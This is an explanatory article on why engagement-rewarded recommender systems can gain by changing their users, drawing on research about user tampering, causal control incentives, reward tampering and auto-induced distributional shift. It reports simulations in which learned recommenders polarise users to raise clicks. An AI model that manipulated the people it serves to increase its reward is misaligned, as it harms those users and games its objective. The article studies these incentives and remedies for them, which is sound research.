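# Incentives to influence users in recommender systems, and reward designs meant to remove them

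## Recommender systems and the loop between feed and user

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user from a set too large to browse, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page. Many of the largest systems choose items by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) explains that engagement makes money for platforms funded by advertising, because people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements and provide more data for targeting later ones.

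A recommender system rewarded for engagement can earn more reward by getting better at finding what a user already likes, or by changing the user into someone who engages more. Changing the user is possible because the feed and the user influence each other over time. Since the late 2010s, AI safety researchers have worried about this kind of influence, and they have proposed several reward designs under which a system would gain nothing from it.

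### One turn of the cycle

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its recommendation code, so its feed is unusually easy to trace. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the version released in 2025. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The software then adjusts some scores, applies a few more filters and mixes the top posts with advertisements. Other large platforms work in much the same order, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, though their predictions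 and weights differ.

The weights carry the platform's judgement of what a reaction is worth. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is its weight. In X's 2023 system a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Take two posts with made-up predictions. Post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, which gives 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. Post B has a 0.5% chance of a reply, 3% of a repost and 30% of a like, and scores about 0.25. Post A goes on top. In August 2026 X published weights for a newer version of the system, in which a reply counts for only 5.0. Put that single change into the sum and A falls to 0.16 while B scores about 0.21, so the order flips, although the posts and the user are the same as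 before. (The 2025 release contained no production weights at all. Outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it valued, as Bekavac and Mayer complain.)

The user scrolls past most of the list, likes one post and replies to another. The platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and later retrains its prediction model on that log. The platform then uses the retrained model to produce the next list. This creates a feedback loop in which users' choices supply the training data and the resulting recommendations affect their next choices.

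Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the cycle in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, using Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability, and otherwise from items they already know about or come across independently. After a set number of steps, the recommender retrains on the accumulated choices. The variety of what each simulated user consumed fell as the loop continued, under every recommender they tried.

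### Recommendation as a decision problem

Engineers who want a system to look beyond the next click commonly describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices in sequence when each choice affects the situation in which the next one arises. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out its parts for a media feed:

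- The state, s, is what the system has to go on at a given moment. Usually this is a summary of recent behaviour, for example the user's clicks on each category of item over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
- The action, a, is the item or list of items that the system shows.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that showing a in state s leads to the new state s′.
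- The reward function, R, turns what happened into a number, typically from clicks or likes.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the system picks an action given the state. If r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next and so on, the value of a policy is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

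where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring, and the best policy is the one with the highest J.

The discount factor fixes the system's horizon, that is, how many future steps of reward matter to it. With γ at 0 every term after r₀ vanishes and the system is myopic: it counts only the present step. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a click today, and with γ at 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. (A designer can also set the horizon by simply cutting the sum off after a certain number of steps.)

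So far the model represents the user only through a record of their behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate what this leaves out with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records of them, but Alice will probably click on an article about federal politics and Bob probably will not. They differ in their user state, which is the preferences, beliefs, moods and habits that determine how a person responds to items. The system never observes this state directly, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add it as a hidden variable to a causal influence diagram (a graph of what affects what in a decision problem). They draw an arrow into it from each recommendation because what people read can change what interests them.

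Once the model includes that arrow, the transition function describes, among other things, how people change. A learning system can use this without having any concept of a person. If certain lists tend to lead to states in which users click more readily, policies that show those lists have a higher J.

### Click prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Whether a system learns such patterns depends a good deal on what its training optimises. In supervised click prediction, training minimises the gap between the predicted probability of a click and what the user did. A model that correctly predicts that a user will ignore everything scores very well, and its score does not improve just because users click more. The system favours engagement only afterwards, when a separate rule puts the items with the highest predictions at the top.

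A contextual bandit optimises engagement itself. It shows an item, observes the reward and shifts towards items that have produced high rewards with similar users, occasionally trying uncertain ones to learn about them. Even over millions of rounds, a bandit in its standard form treats each visit as independent of earlier ones and does not account for how today's item affects the user's state tomorrow.

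Reinforcement learning optimises J, the whole discounted sum, so it does include that effect. An item that earns no click can be the best one to show if it leads to a state where later clicks are plentiful.

Optimising recommendations over a longer horizon can benefit users. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) wrote that most practical recommenders of any importance optimised myopically for one user at a time, and that users lost long-term value as a result. A music service that counts only the present song has little reason to risk an unfamiliar one, even if the listener would come to love it. With a longer horizon, the later listening counts too. But a system that maximises total clicks over time gives the same credit to a compulsive habit if it produces as many clicks. Standard engagement metrics put no value, positive or negative, on a change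 in preferences, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A system could completely change a user's tastes and still appear to perform well.

### What changes: the data or the person

The loop between feed and user takes two forms, which are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same clicks. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, which covers automated decisions in general.

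In one kind of feedback loop, what the feed shows affects what the system learns about the user. Suppose someone with a flat tyre watches a video on mending bicycles. The feed offers more cycling videos, the person watches a few because nothing better is on offer, and the log now looks like that of a cycling enthusiast. Gardening videos would have interested them more, but the feed never showed any, so the system has no data on them. The person's interests have not changed. Pagan and colleagues call this a machine-learning model feedback loop and compare it to hiring software that gets data only on the candidates it selected.

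In the other route, what the feed shows changes the user. Someone with no interest in chess sees a few lively clips, starts to play, and a month later wants chess videos. The log reflects this person's interests accurately both at the start and at the end, but the interests themselves have changed. Pagan and colleagues call this an individual feedback loop, and their example is a reader whose political opinions shift with the news articles that a recommender promotes.

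They also simulated the feedback loop. Each user has a level of interest in one item, between 0 and 1. The system estimates that interest from past clicks and recommends the item whenever its estimate is above 0.5. After each round, the user's interest moves part of the way towards what the system recommended. Users who began with high interest saw the item and became more interested, while those who began with low interest became less interested, so the population ended up polarised. In another version, users' interests stayed fixed and only the record of their behaviour changed. The system had started out underestimating one group's interest, and the new observations removed that error. The effect of feedback therefore depends a great deal on whether it changes users' interests or only the data about them.

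Logs from real platforms seldom show whether the system has formed a wrong picture of a user or the user has changed. The two can be hard to separate even in a simulation. In the one by Barlacchi and colleagues, users' tastes depend partly on what they have already consumed, so the fall in variety reflects both effects. The remedies differ. Showing a wider range of items, or correcting the training data for what users never had the chance to see, can repair a wrong picture of a person, but correcting the data cannot reverse a change in the person. Much of the technical work on feedback loops deals with the data, and the systematic review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) concentrates on that kind of loop so that the methods it covers can be compared. Users may also be able to protect themselves. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive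 Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who know that content affects them and consume less of it as a result. They prove that such people can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still getting some value from the platform, though this assumes that people notice the effect.

### Influence, incentive and manipulation

Influence is any effect of the system on the user's state. Every policy has some influence, as Carroll and colleagues stress, even one as innocuous as a chronological feed. Influence does not require planning either. The simulated recommender that polarised its users was a click predictor with a cut-off of 0.5 and no planning horizon.

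A recommender system has an incentive to influence users when it can gain reward by changing them. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why it might. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, which makes users with those tastes easier to please, or strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones. In either case, a system with a long horizon can gain by shifting users' preferences, beyond whatever influence it would have had anyway. The incentive comes from the set-up, and a particular learning method may or may not learn to exploit it.

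The meaning of "manipulation" is contested. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, define it very broadly, as "deliberately influencing a person's behaviour to benefit some objective". They imagine a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, put up posters of people enjoying themselves, or hand out free, heavily salted snacks. All three count as manipulation under their definition, though most people would probably use the word only for the salted snacks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a more specific term, "user tampering", for cases where a recommender shifts a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Whether their term applies depends on how the change helps to earn reward, not on whether the user ends up worse off.

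### How the worry entered AI safety

Albanie and colleagues described the problem in terms of reinforcement learning in 2017, with an estimate of the user's mental state as part of the system's state, but Stuart Russell's version is the one that became well known. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can do better by making users more predictable than by just showing them what they like, because it can then give them items they are almost sure to click on. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable than moderates. Russell saw this as a present-day case of a general danger, that of machines pursuing a fixed objective which leaves out something people care about. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the argument, says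 that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and lists as an open problem how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy. The argument requires that extreme users are in fact easier to predict, that the feed can move people in that direction, and that the gain in clicks is large enough for a learning system to detect among all those it can win by serving people as they are. Such an incentive could exist in principle without any deployed system having acted on it. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

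## How paying for observed engagement creates an incentive to change users

Take a recommender with only two kinds of item, calm ones and outrage ones, which it shows to a user one at a time. The user starts in a neutral state, N. There is also a sensitised state, S, in which the same person clicks less on calm items and much more on outrage. The click probabilities are:

| | Calm item | Outrage item |
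|---|---|---|
| State N | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| State S | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Showing the user one outrage item permanently moves them from N to S, whether or not they click on it. Each click earns the system a reward of 1. The figures are made up and the psychology is crude, but the example is small enough to solve by hand.

A feed of only calm items leaves the user in N and earns, on average, 0.5T clicks over T items. A feed of only outrage earns 0.2 on the first item, because the user is still in N when they see it, and 0.8 on each of the T − 1 items after that:

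0.2 + 0.8(T − 1)

If the system shows one item, the calm feed gets 0.5 clicks and the outrage feed gets 0.2. Over two items, each feed gets 1.0. Over ten, the calm feed gets 5.0 and the outrage feed gets 7.4.

The first outrage item earns 0.2 clicks instead of 0.5, but every later outrage item earns 0.8. The second item makes up the loss of 0.3, and each one after it earns 0.3 more than it would have in an all-calm feed. Mixing the two feeds doesn't help, because each step of delay before the first outrage item loses 0.3, and once the user is in S a calm item earns only 0.3. So for any T above 2, the system earns the most clicks by showing only outrage items from the start.

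Much the same holds for a system that discounts future clicks and has no fixed end. With a discount factor of γ, the calm feed is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and the outrage feed 0.2 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that outrage comes out ahead when

0.2 + 0.6γ > 0.5

which means when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the two totals are 5.0 and 7.4, the same as for ten undiscounted items. A myopic system, with γ at 0, would choose calm items for a user in N.

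Once users are in S, they do click most on outrage, so a log that starts there looks like successful personalisation. A platform that tried both feeds on similar users for ten items each would get 48% more clicks from the outrage feed. It might well adopt that feed even if no one intended to change users.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

With two states and two kinds of item, we can compute the best policy and its effect on the user. Nobody has the table needed to do this for a real platform, so researchers have tried to identify the incentive from the structure of the problem alone. Their usual tool is the causal influence diagram. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once it is good at maximising its objective.

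A diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares) represent the system's choices, utility nodes (diamonds) represent its rewards, and structure nodes (circles) represent the other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one variable affects another. The arrows may not form a loop, so a process that repeats over time needs a separate set of nodes for each time step.

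In the recommendation example that Everitt and colleagues use, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. The system picks posts with the help of a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, since some suit the user better than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which then affect clicks:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

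This second route creates an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to influence a variable because the system can gain reward through it. The incentive exists only if the variable is worth controlling and the system's decision can affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, explains why the first condition is not enough. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if none of its moves can bring that about, the gain doesn't help predict how the program will play. Similarly, a recommender might earn more clicks if the user's original opinions had been different, but no post can change those.

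Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The two variables that meet this condition in the recommendation diagram are the clicks, as the designers intended, and the user's influenced opinions.

If the diagram has no path from the decision through the variable to the reward, then either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the reward, so the system has nothing to gain through the variable. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, provided that the diagram is correct. The other half of the proof takes any diagram that does contain a path and constructs a case in which the incentive is real. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, so a decision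 of 1 produces a reward of 1 and a decision of 0 produces a reward of 0. Because this half needs only one such case, the presence of a path shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive.

The theorem covers a single decision, but a feed makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues handle this by treating the choice of a whole policy as the decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead draw a separate action, state and reward for each time step, then assume a policy for the later actions so that only the present action is left to choose. In both approaches, the path through the user exists as long as some reward arrives after the user has changed.

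### Why the numbers matter

The exact definition shows how much the diagram leaves open. Suppose the system follows its best policy, and call the total reward U. Now imagine that the system still shows the same items but that the variable of interest takes the value it would have had under some other decision. Call the total reward in that imagined case U′. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the variable if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision gives

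E[U′] ≠ E[U]

In the two-state example with ten items, the best policy is to always show outrage, which gives E[U] = 7.4. U′ is the reward when the feed still shows outrage but the user is held in N, the state a calm feed would have left them in. The user then clicks on each item with probability 0.2, for an expected total of 2.0. Almost three-quarters of the expected reward depends on the user having changed, so there is an incentive to change them.

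Small changes to the click probabilities can reverse or remove the incentive without changing the diagram. The table below gives three versions of the example, each covering ten items.

| | Original | Outrage pays less in S | Calm items also unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm clicks in N / S | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Outrage clicks in N / S | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.45 | 0.2 / 0.45 |
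| Best feed | Outrage | Calm | Calm |
| E[U] | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| E[U′], with the state the other feed would produce | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Incentive | Move the user to S | Keep the user in N | None |

In the middle version, the user still becomes keener on outrage after seeing it, but never enough to make up for what the system loses on calm items. There is still an incentive under the formal definition, because a user in S would click less on the calm feed, but it is an incentive to leave the user as they are. The definition uses only a "not equal" sign, so it covers incentives to change the user and incentives to avoid changing them. In the last version, the best feed earns 5.0 whatever state the user is in. A path still runs through the user, because outrage items change them and a changed user clicks more on outrage, but an optimal system neither gains nor loses from the change.

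Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a causal diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that drawing one requires knowing the causal relationships. For recommender systems, few people would deny that what someone reads can affect what they think. But because this effect is so widely accepted, including it in a diagram reveals little about any particular platform. Whether a recommender gains by changing its users depends on how much they change, how much more they click afterward, how long the change lasts, and what the system gives up in the meantime.

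The incentive also doesn't depend on whether the change is bad for the user. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a harmless example. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Most people would say that this user had discovered an interest. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts earn 2.0, so a click-maximising system shows pandas. As in the outrage example, later clicks from a more responsive user outweigh an early loss.

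Everitt and colleagues do not count influence that is only a side effect as a control incentive. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, they agreed that a system can still influence a variable on which it has no control incentive, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make that clearer. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns why a system chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable.

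### User tampering, learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply this machinery to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. They write θ for the hidden variable that the case of Alice and Bob calls for, the user's interests at each time step. Today's recommendation affects tomorrow's θ, which affects the next record of clicks, which determines the reward:

recommendation → θ → recorded behaviour → reward

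Another path runs from the recommendation through recorded behaviour to the reward without passing through θ. This path is harmless because the system gets clicks by showing people what they already like.

They derive two definitions from the path through θ. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some time step. A system has an instrumental goal if it can cause a change and that change raises its expected reward. This requires a gain, whereas the control incentive requires only a difference. In the two-state example, tampering is learnable when the system counts three or more items, but not when it counts one.

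The second definition is about what a system has learned. It compares the policy that training produced with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in any state, the recommender *exploits* user tampering. In the two-state example, without the link from outrage to S, the user would stay in N forever and training would settle on calm items. With the link in place and ten items to show, good training settles on outrage instead, so the system exploits tampering.

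This comparison makes the idea testable in a simulation, where a researcher can turn off the effect on preferences and train the system again, but not on a live platform. The definition is also broader than its name suggests. Suppose users enjoy clickbait at first but gradually tire of the whole feed if they see too much of it. A long-horizon system might limit clickbait to keep them interested, though it would have shown them plenty if its recommendations didn't affect preferences. Taken literally, the definition counts that restraint as exploiting user tampering.

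### Tampering with transitions

The word "tampering" comes from research on reward tampering, in which a system obtains reward by interfering with the process that computes it. Earlier work in that area had suggested that manipulating users might be a form of reward tampering, and Carey and colleagues introduce their social media example with the worry that systems will manipulate their own objective. The comparison has some appeal because the user's reaction determines whether a recommendation receives any reward.

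Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that reward tampering and user tampering have different causal structures. In reward tampering, the reward function has parameters with an intended value that doesn't depend on what the system does. The system receives reward according to its estimate of those parameters and can gain by corrupting that estimate. In a recommender that counts clicks, the reward function is fixed and fully known, with each click worth 1. The user is part of the environment, and θ is a hidden parameter of the transition function. In the two-state example, the move to S raises the probability of a click from 0.2 to 0.8 but doesn't change the reward for a click. They therefore call user tampering a kind of transition tampering.

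Several remedies for reward tampering rely on an assumption called uninformativity. For a recommender, it would mean that the user's hidden interests at one step don't affect the state the system observes at the next. The assumption fails because the observed state consists of clicks, which depend on the user's interests. A designer could satisfy it only by removing all trace of past behaviour from the state, but then the system could not learn how its recommendations affect later reward, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning. One proposed remedy, rewarding the system for the engagement that a fixed model of the user predicts, does not need the assumption but has other problems.

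How clearly changing the user differs from interfering with the reward depends on what the designer means the reward to represent. If clicks are simply what the platform sells, a system that changes the user changes its environment but leaves the reward function alone. If the designer treats the user's reactions as evidence of what is good for that user, a system that changes those reactions also interferes with the standard used to judge it. In both cases, the system can earn more reward by changing how the user reacts.

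### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to test whether a learning system would learn to increase engagement by changing users. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left, centre or right political source. There are five types of user, each with an initial probability of clicking on each source.

| User | Left source | Centre source | Right source |
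|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing user sees an item from the right-wing source, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way, and centrists do not react. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from their own side would be unrealistic.

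The recommender sees none of these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: how many items it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked. It earns 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the method adjusts the estimate by

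Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. This is how credit for later clicks gets back to the items that made them more likely. If left-wing items do unusually well in states where the count of right-wing items is already high, the estimates for those states rise, and after that the estimates for showing the right-wing items that lead to them. The method needs no representation of opinions or of polarisation.

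Commercial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular method because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even if a more profitable one existed. (Strictly, the proof requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and six counts are only a partial guide to a user's hidden preferences.)

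They trained the system on users drawn at random from the five types, then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each type. With left-wing users, the policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the 30 steps, it showed centrist and left-wing items, apparently to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the users were by then much more likely to click. With right-wing users it followed the same phases with left and right swapped. It kept showing centrists, whom its choices could not polarise, what they had liked at the start. The same three phases appeared with left-wing and right-wing users whose probabilities had not appeared in training, and several rounds of retraining produced similar policies.

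A rough calculation shows why this strategy earns more clicks. Suppose the system already knows that the user is strong-left, and each right-wing item multiplies the user's left-wing click probability by a constant 1.1. Thirty left-wing items would earn 12 clicks. Seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones would earn about 0.7 + 17.25, or nearly 18 clicks, because seven right-wing items are enough to raise the left-wing click probability from 0.4 to its cap of 0.75. If the factor were below about 1.026, even one right-wing item would lose more clicks than it gained, and the best policy would be to show this user only left-wing items.

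Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with two simpler ones. One recommended items at random. The other, a crude imitation of a bandit, did so for the first ten steps and then stuck to whichever source had the best record with that user. The bandit-like policy got about as much reward as the learned one. They take this as a further reason for concern, since the system kept converging on polarisation when a less harmful policy would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that deliberate polarisation added only modest reward in this environment. But the comparison is flawed, because about a third of the bandit-like policy's ten random items come from the side opposed to a partisan user, so it polarises people by accident and then benefits from it. A system trained with the polarising effect switched off, as in the second definition of user tampering, would give a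 better measure of how much reward deliberate polarisation adds.

### What was built in

The simulated users became polarised because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that polarised them. They say that the rule is greatly simplified and that they wanted an environment in which tampering was possible. The simulation shows that when tampering is possible, an ordinary learning method with a long horizon can discover how to do it from click counts alone and can identify which users it works on. It cannot show that real feeds polarise people, or that polarised people click more.

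The simulation's rule is based on research on Twitter users who saw opposing political views, but other evidence on that effect is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* includes a Twitter experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and a two-month Facebook field experiment in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility between political camps. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* describes research on this kind of backfire in which Republicans took more conservative positions after seeing more liberal content, but Democrats did not move to the left after seeing right-leaning content. The simulation applies the effect equally to both sides. It also assumes that a shift in attitude leads directly to more clicks on one's own side, which these findings do not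 show, and the incentive depends on that assumption.

In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built a simulation with different rules and got a different result. Each user has a political belief between −1 and 1, and the system chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Content close to a user's belief attracts them, while very distant content pushes them away. Users become more open to influence as they click more, and they may leave the platform if they see too much that doesn't interest them. The system learns by deep Q-learning from the last 100 recommendations and clicks. It receives a reward of 1 for each click and a penalty of 1 if the user leaves.

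When rewarded for clicks, the system shifted beliefs only a little on average. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, against 61% for a simple hand-written rule that sampled each user's tastes and then kept showing their favourite category. Fewer of its users left, 15% against 20%. Sparr expected little shift because a plain click reward gave the system no incentive to move anyone. The model's click formula supports this, since the chance of a click depends on how close an item is to the user's belief, and the platform has items for every belief. A user on the far left is therefore about as easy to please as one in the centre, and moving someone between the two gains the system almost nothing. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, recommendations also affect beliefs and beliefs affect clicks, but there polarisation could nearly double a strong partisan's click rate.

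Sparr then changed the reward but kept the users the same. When the system earned reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right items, it drove most users to the two extremes. It first showed users who leaned slightly to one side content that matched their views, which raised their engagement and made them easier to influence. It then showed them more extreme material. When the system earned reward only for clicks on moderate items, it drew users towards the centre. The click rates were 59% and 51% respectively, so neither policy would have appealed to a platform that wanted clicks of any kind.

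The small shift under the plain click reward may be partly due to how the system was trained. It trained for 150,000 rounds, after which Sparr saw no further improvement, while the other two systems trained for a million. Even then, a neural network can fail to find a better policy when one exists. The click-reward system still changed beliefs. By the end, its users had gathered into a few narrow bands of opinion, as had users of the hand-written rule, which did no planning.

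## What short horizons and supervised training do to the incentive

In the two-state example, a system that counts only the present click shows calm items to a neutral user and leaves that user in N. A model trained only to predict clicks has even less incentive to move the user. Shortening the horizon, or predicting clicks instead of maximising them, is therefore the natural remedy. With either change, the learner no longer accounts for the later clicks gained by moving the user, but moving the user would still produce them. Other parts of the training process may exploit this, and the feed can change people even if none do.

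### How a click predictor can gain by changing users

Suppose a platform shows whichever item has the higher predicted click probability, and judges its model by squared error, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none). Even a model that predicts the true click probability p has an average error of p(1 − p), because individual clicks depend on chance. Users in N see calm items, which they click with probability 0.5, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Users in S see outrage items, which they click with probability 0.8, so the average error is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and their clicks are easier to predict.

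Now suppose the model wrongly predicts a 0.51 chance that a user in N clicks on outrage. The platform shows the outrage item, and the model's average error on it is about 0.256, barely worse than before. But the user is now in S, where the error on every later item is 0.16, so one bad prediction has permanently improved the model's accuracy.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing some collisions. Snow can also shift the data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause it.

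For a recommender, the shift can take two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, and if the remaining users are easier to predict, the site's accuracy rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Concept shift is a change in what a given user likes. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story once find it more believable, and presume that they will also be more interested in such stories.

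They also separate three things that the word "incentive" often covers. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it has too little data or because another strategy works better. Machine-learning engineers routinely hide incentives. For example, they keep the test set away from a model because any model would score better if it memorised the test questions.

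Ordinary supervised training hides the incentive in the two-state example. Each update moves the prediction towards what the user just did, without counting the later gain in accuracy. Users in N ignore outrage four times out of five, so training brings the mistaken prediction of 0.51 back down to 0.2.

Research on performative prediction, which is prediction that affects the thing it predicts, makes a similar distinction between learning and steering (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). According to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm that only learns fits its model to past data and treats those data as fixed. A firm that steers counts the loss after people have reacted, so it may prefer a model that moves them towards data on which its loss is lower. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) points out that retraining can also settle on a model that has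 the lowest loss on the data it produces, even though another model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would produce. The accurate predictor in the two-state example is such a model. Retraining it on neutral users who see calm items changes nothing, although its error of 0.25 is not the lowest available.

### Adding a round of selection

Training often has a second, outer layer, in which engineers run several versions of a model and keep the ones that do best. Krueger and colleagues asked whether this outer layer could reveal an incentive that the inner learning method hides.

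The experiments mostly used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the method ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and training resumes. Because the copies include everything the learners have learned as well as their settings, the outer layer has more control than in most methods of this kind. It can directly favour any parameters that produce a shift that improves performance.

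Krueger and colleagues tested this on two tasks simple enough that a learner should easily act on an incentive once it is revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on code.

In one task, the learner gets no input and must predict two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the first at every step raises the error on it to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner passes if it keeps forecasting 0 for both.

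Plain gradient descent passed because it adjusts each forecast only toward the number it was meant to predict. Learners often failed under population-based training. A learner whose forecast has drifted above 0.5 tends to have a low error when the method ranks the population, so the method copies it.

### A game against one's past self

The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. The rewards are:

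| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting adds ½ to the present reward and takes 1 off the next. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor of γ, cooperation is worthwhile when γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as for the outrage feed. Cooperating, like showing the first outrage item, gives up something now for a better state later. Cooperation therefore counts as failure in this test, and a learner with γ at 0 is supposed to defect.

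A standard reinforcement learner with γ at 0 defected. Population-based training again often produced learners that cooperated, and did so more often with large populations and short intervals between selection steps. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that does exceptionally well over several rounds, and shorter intervals create more chances for it to be copied.

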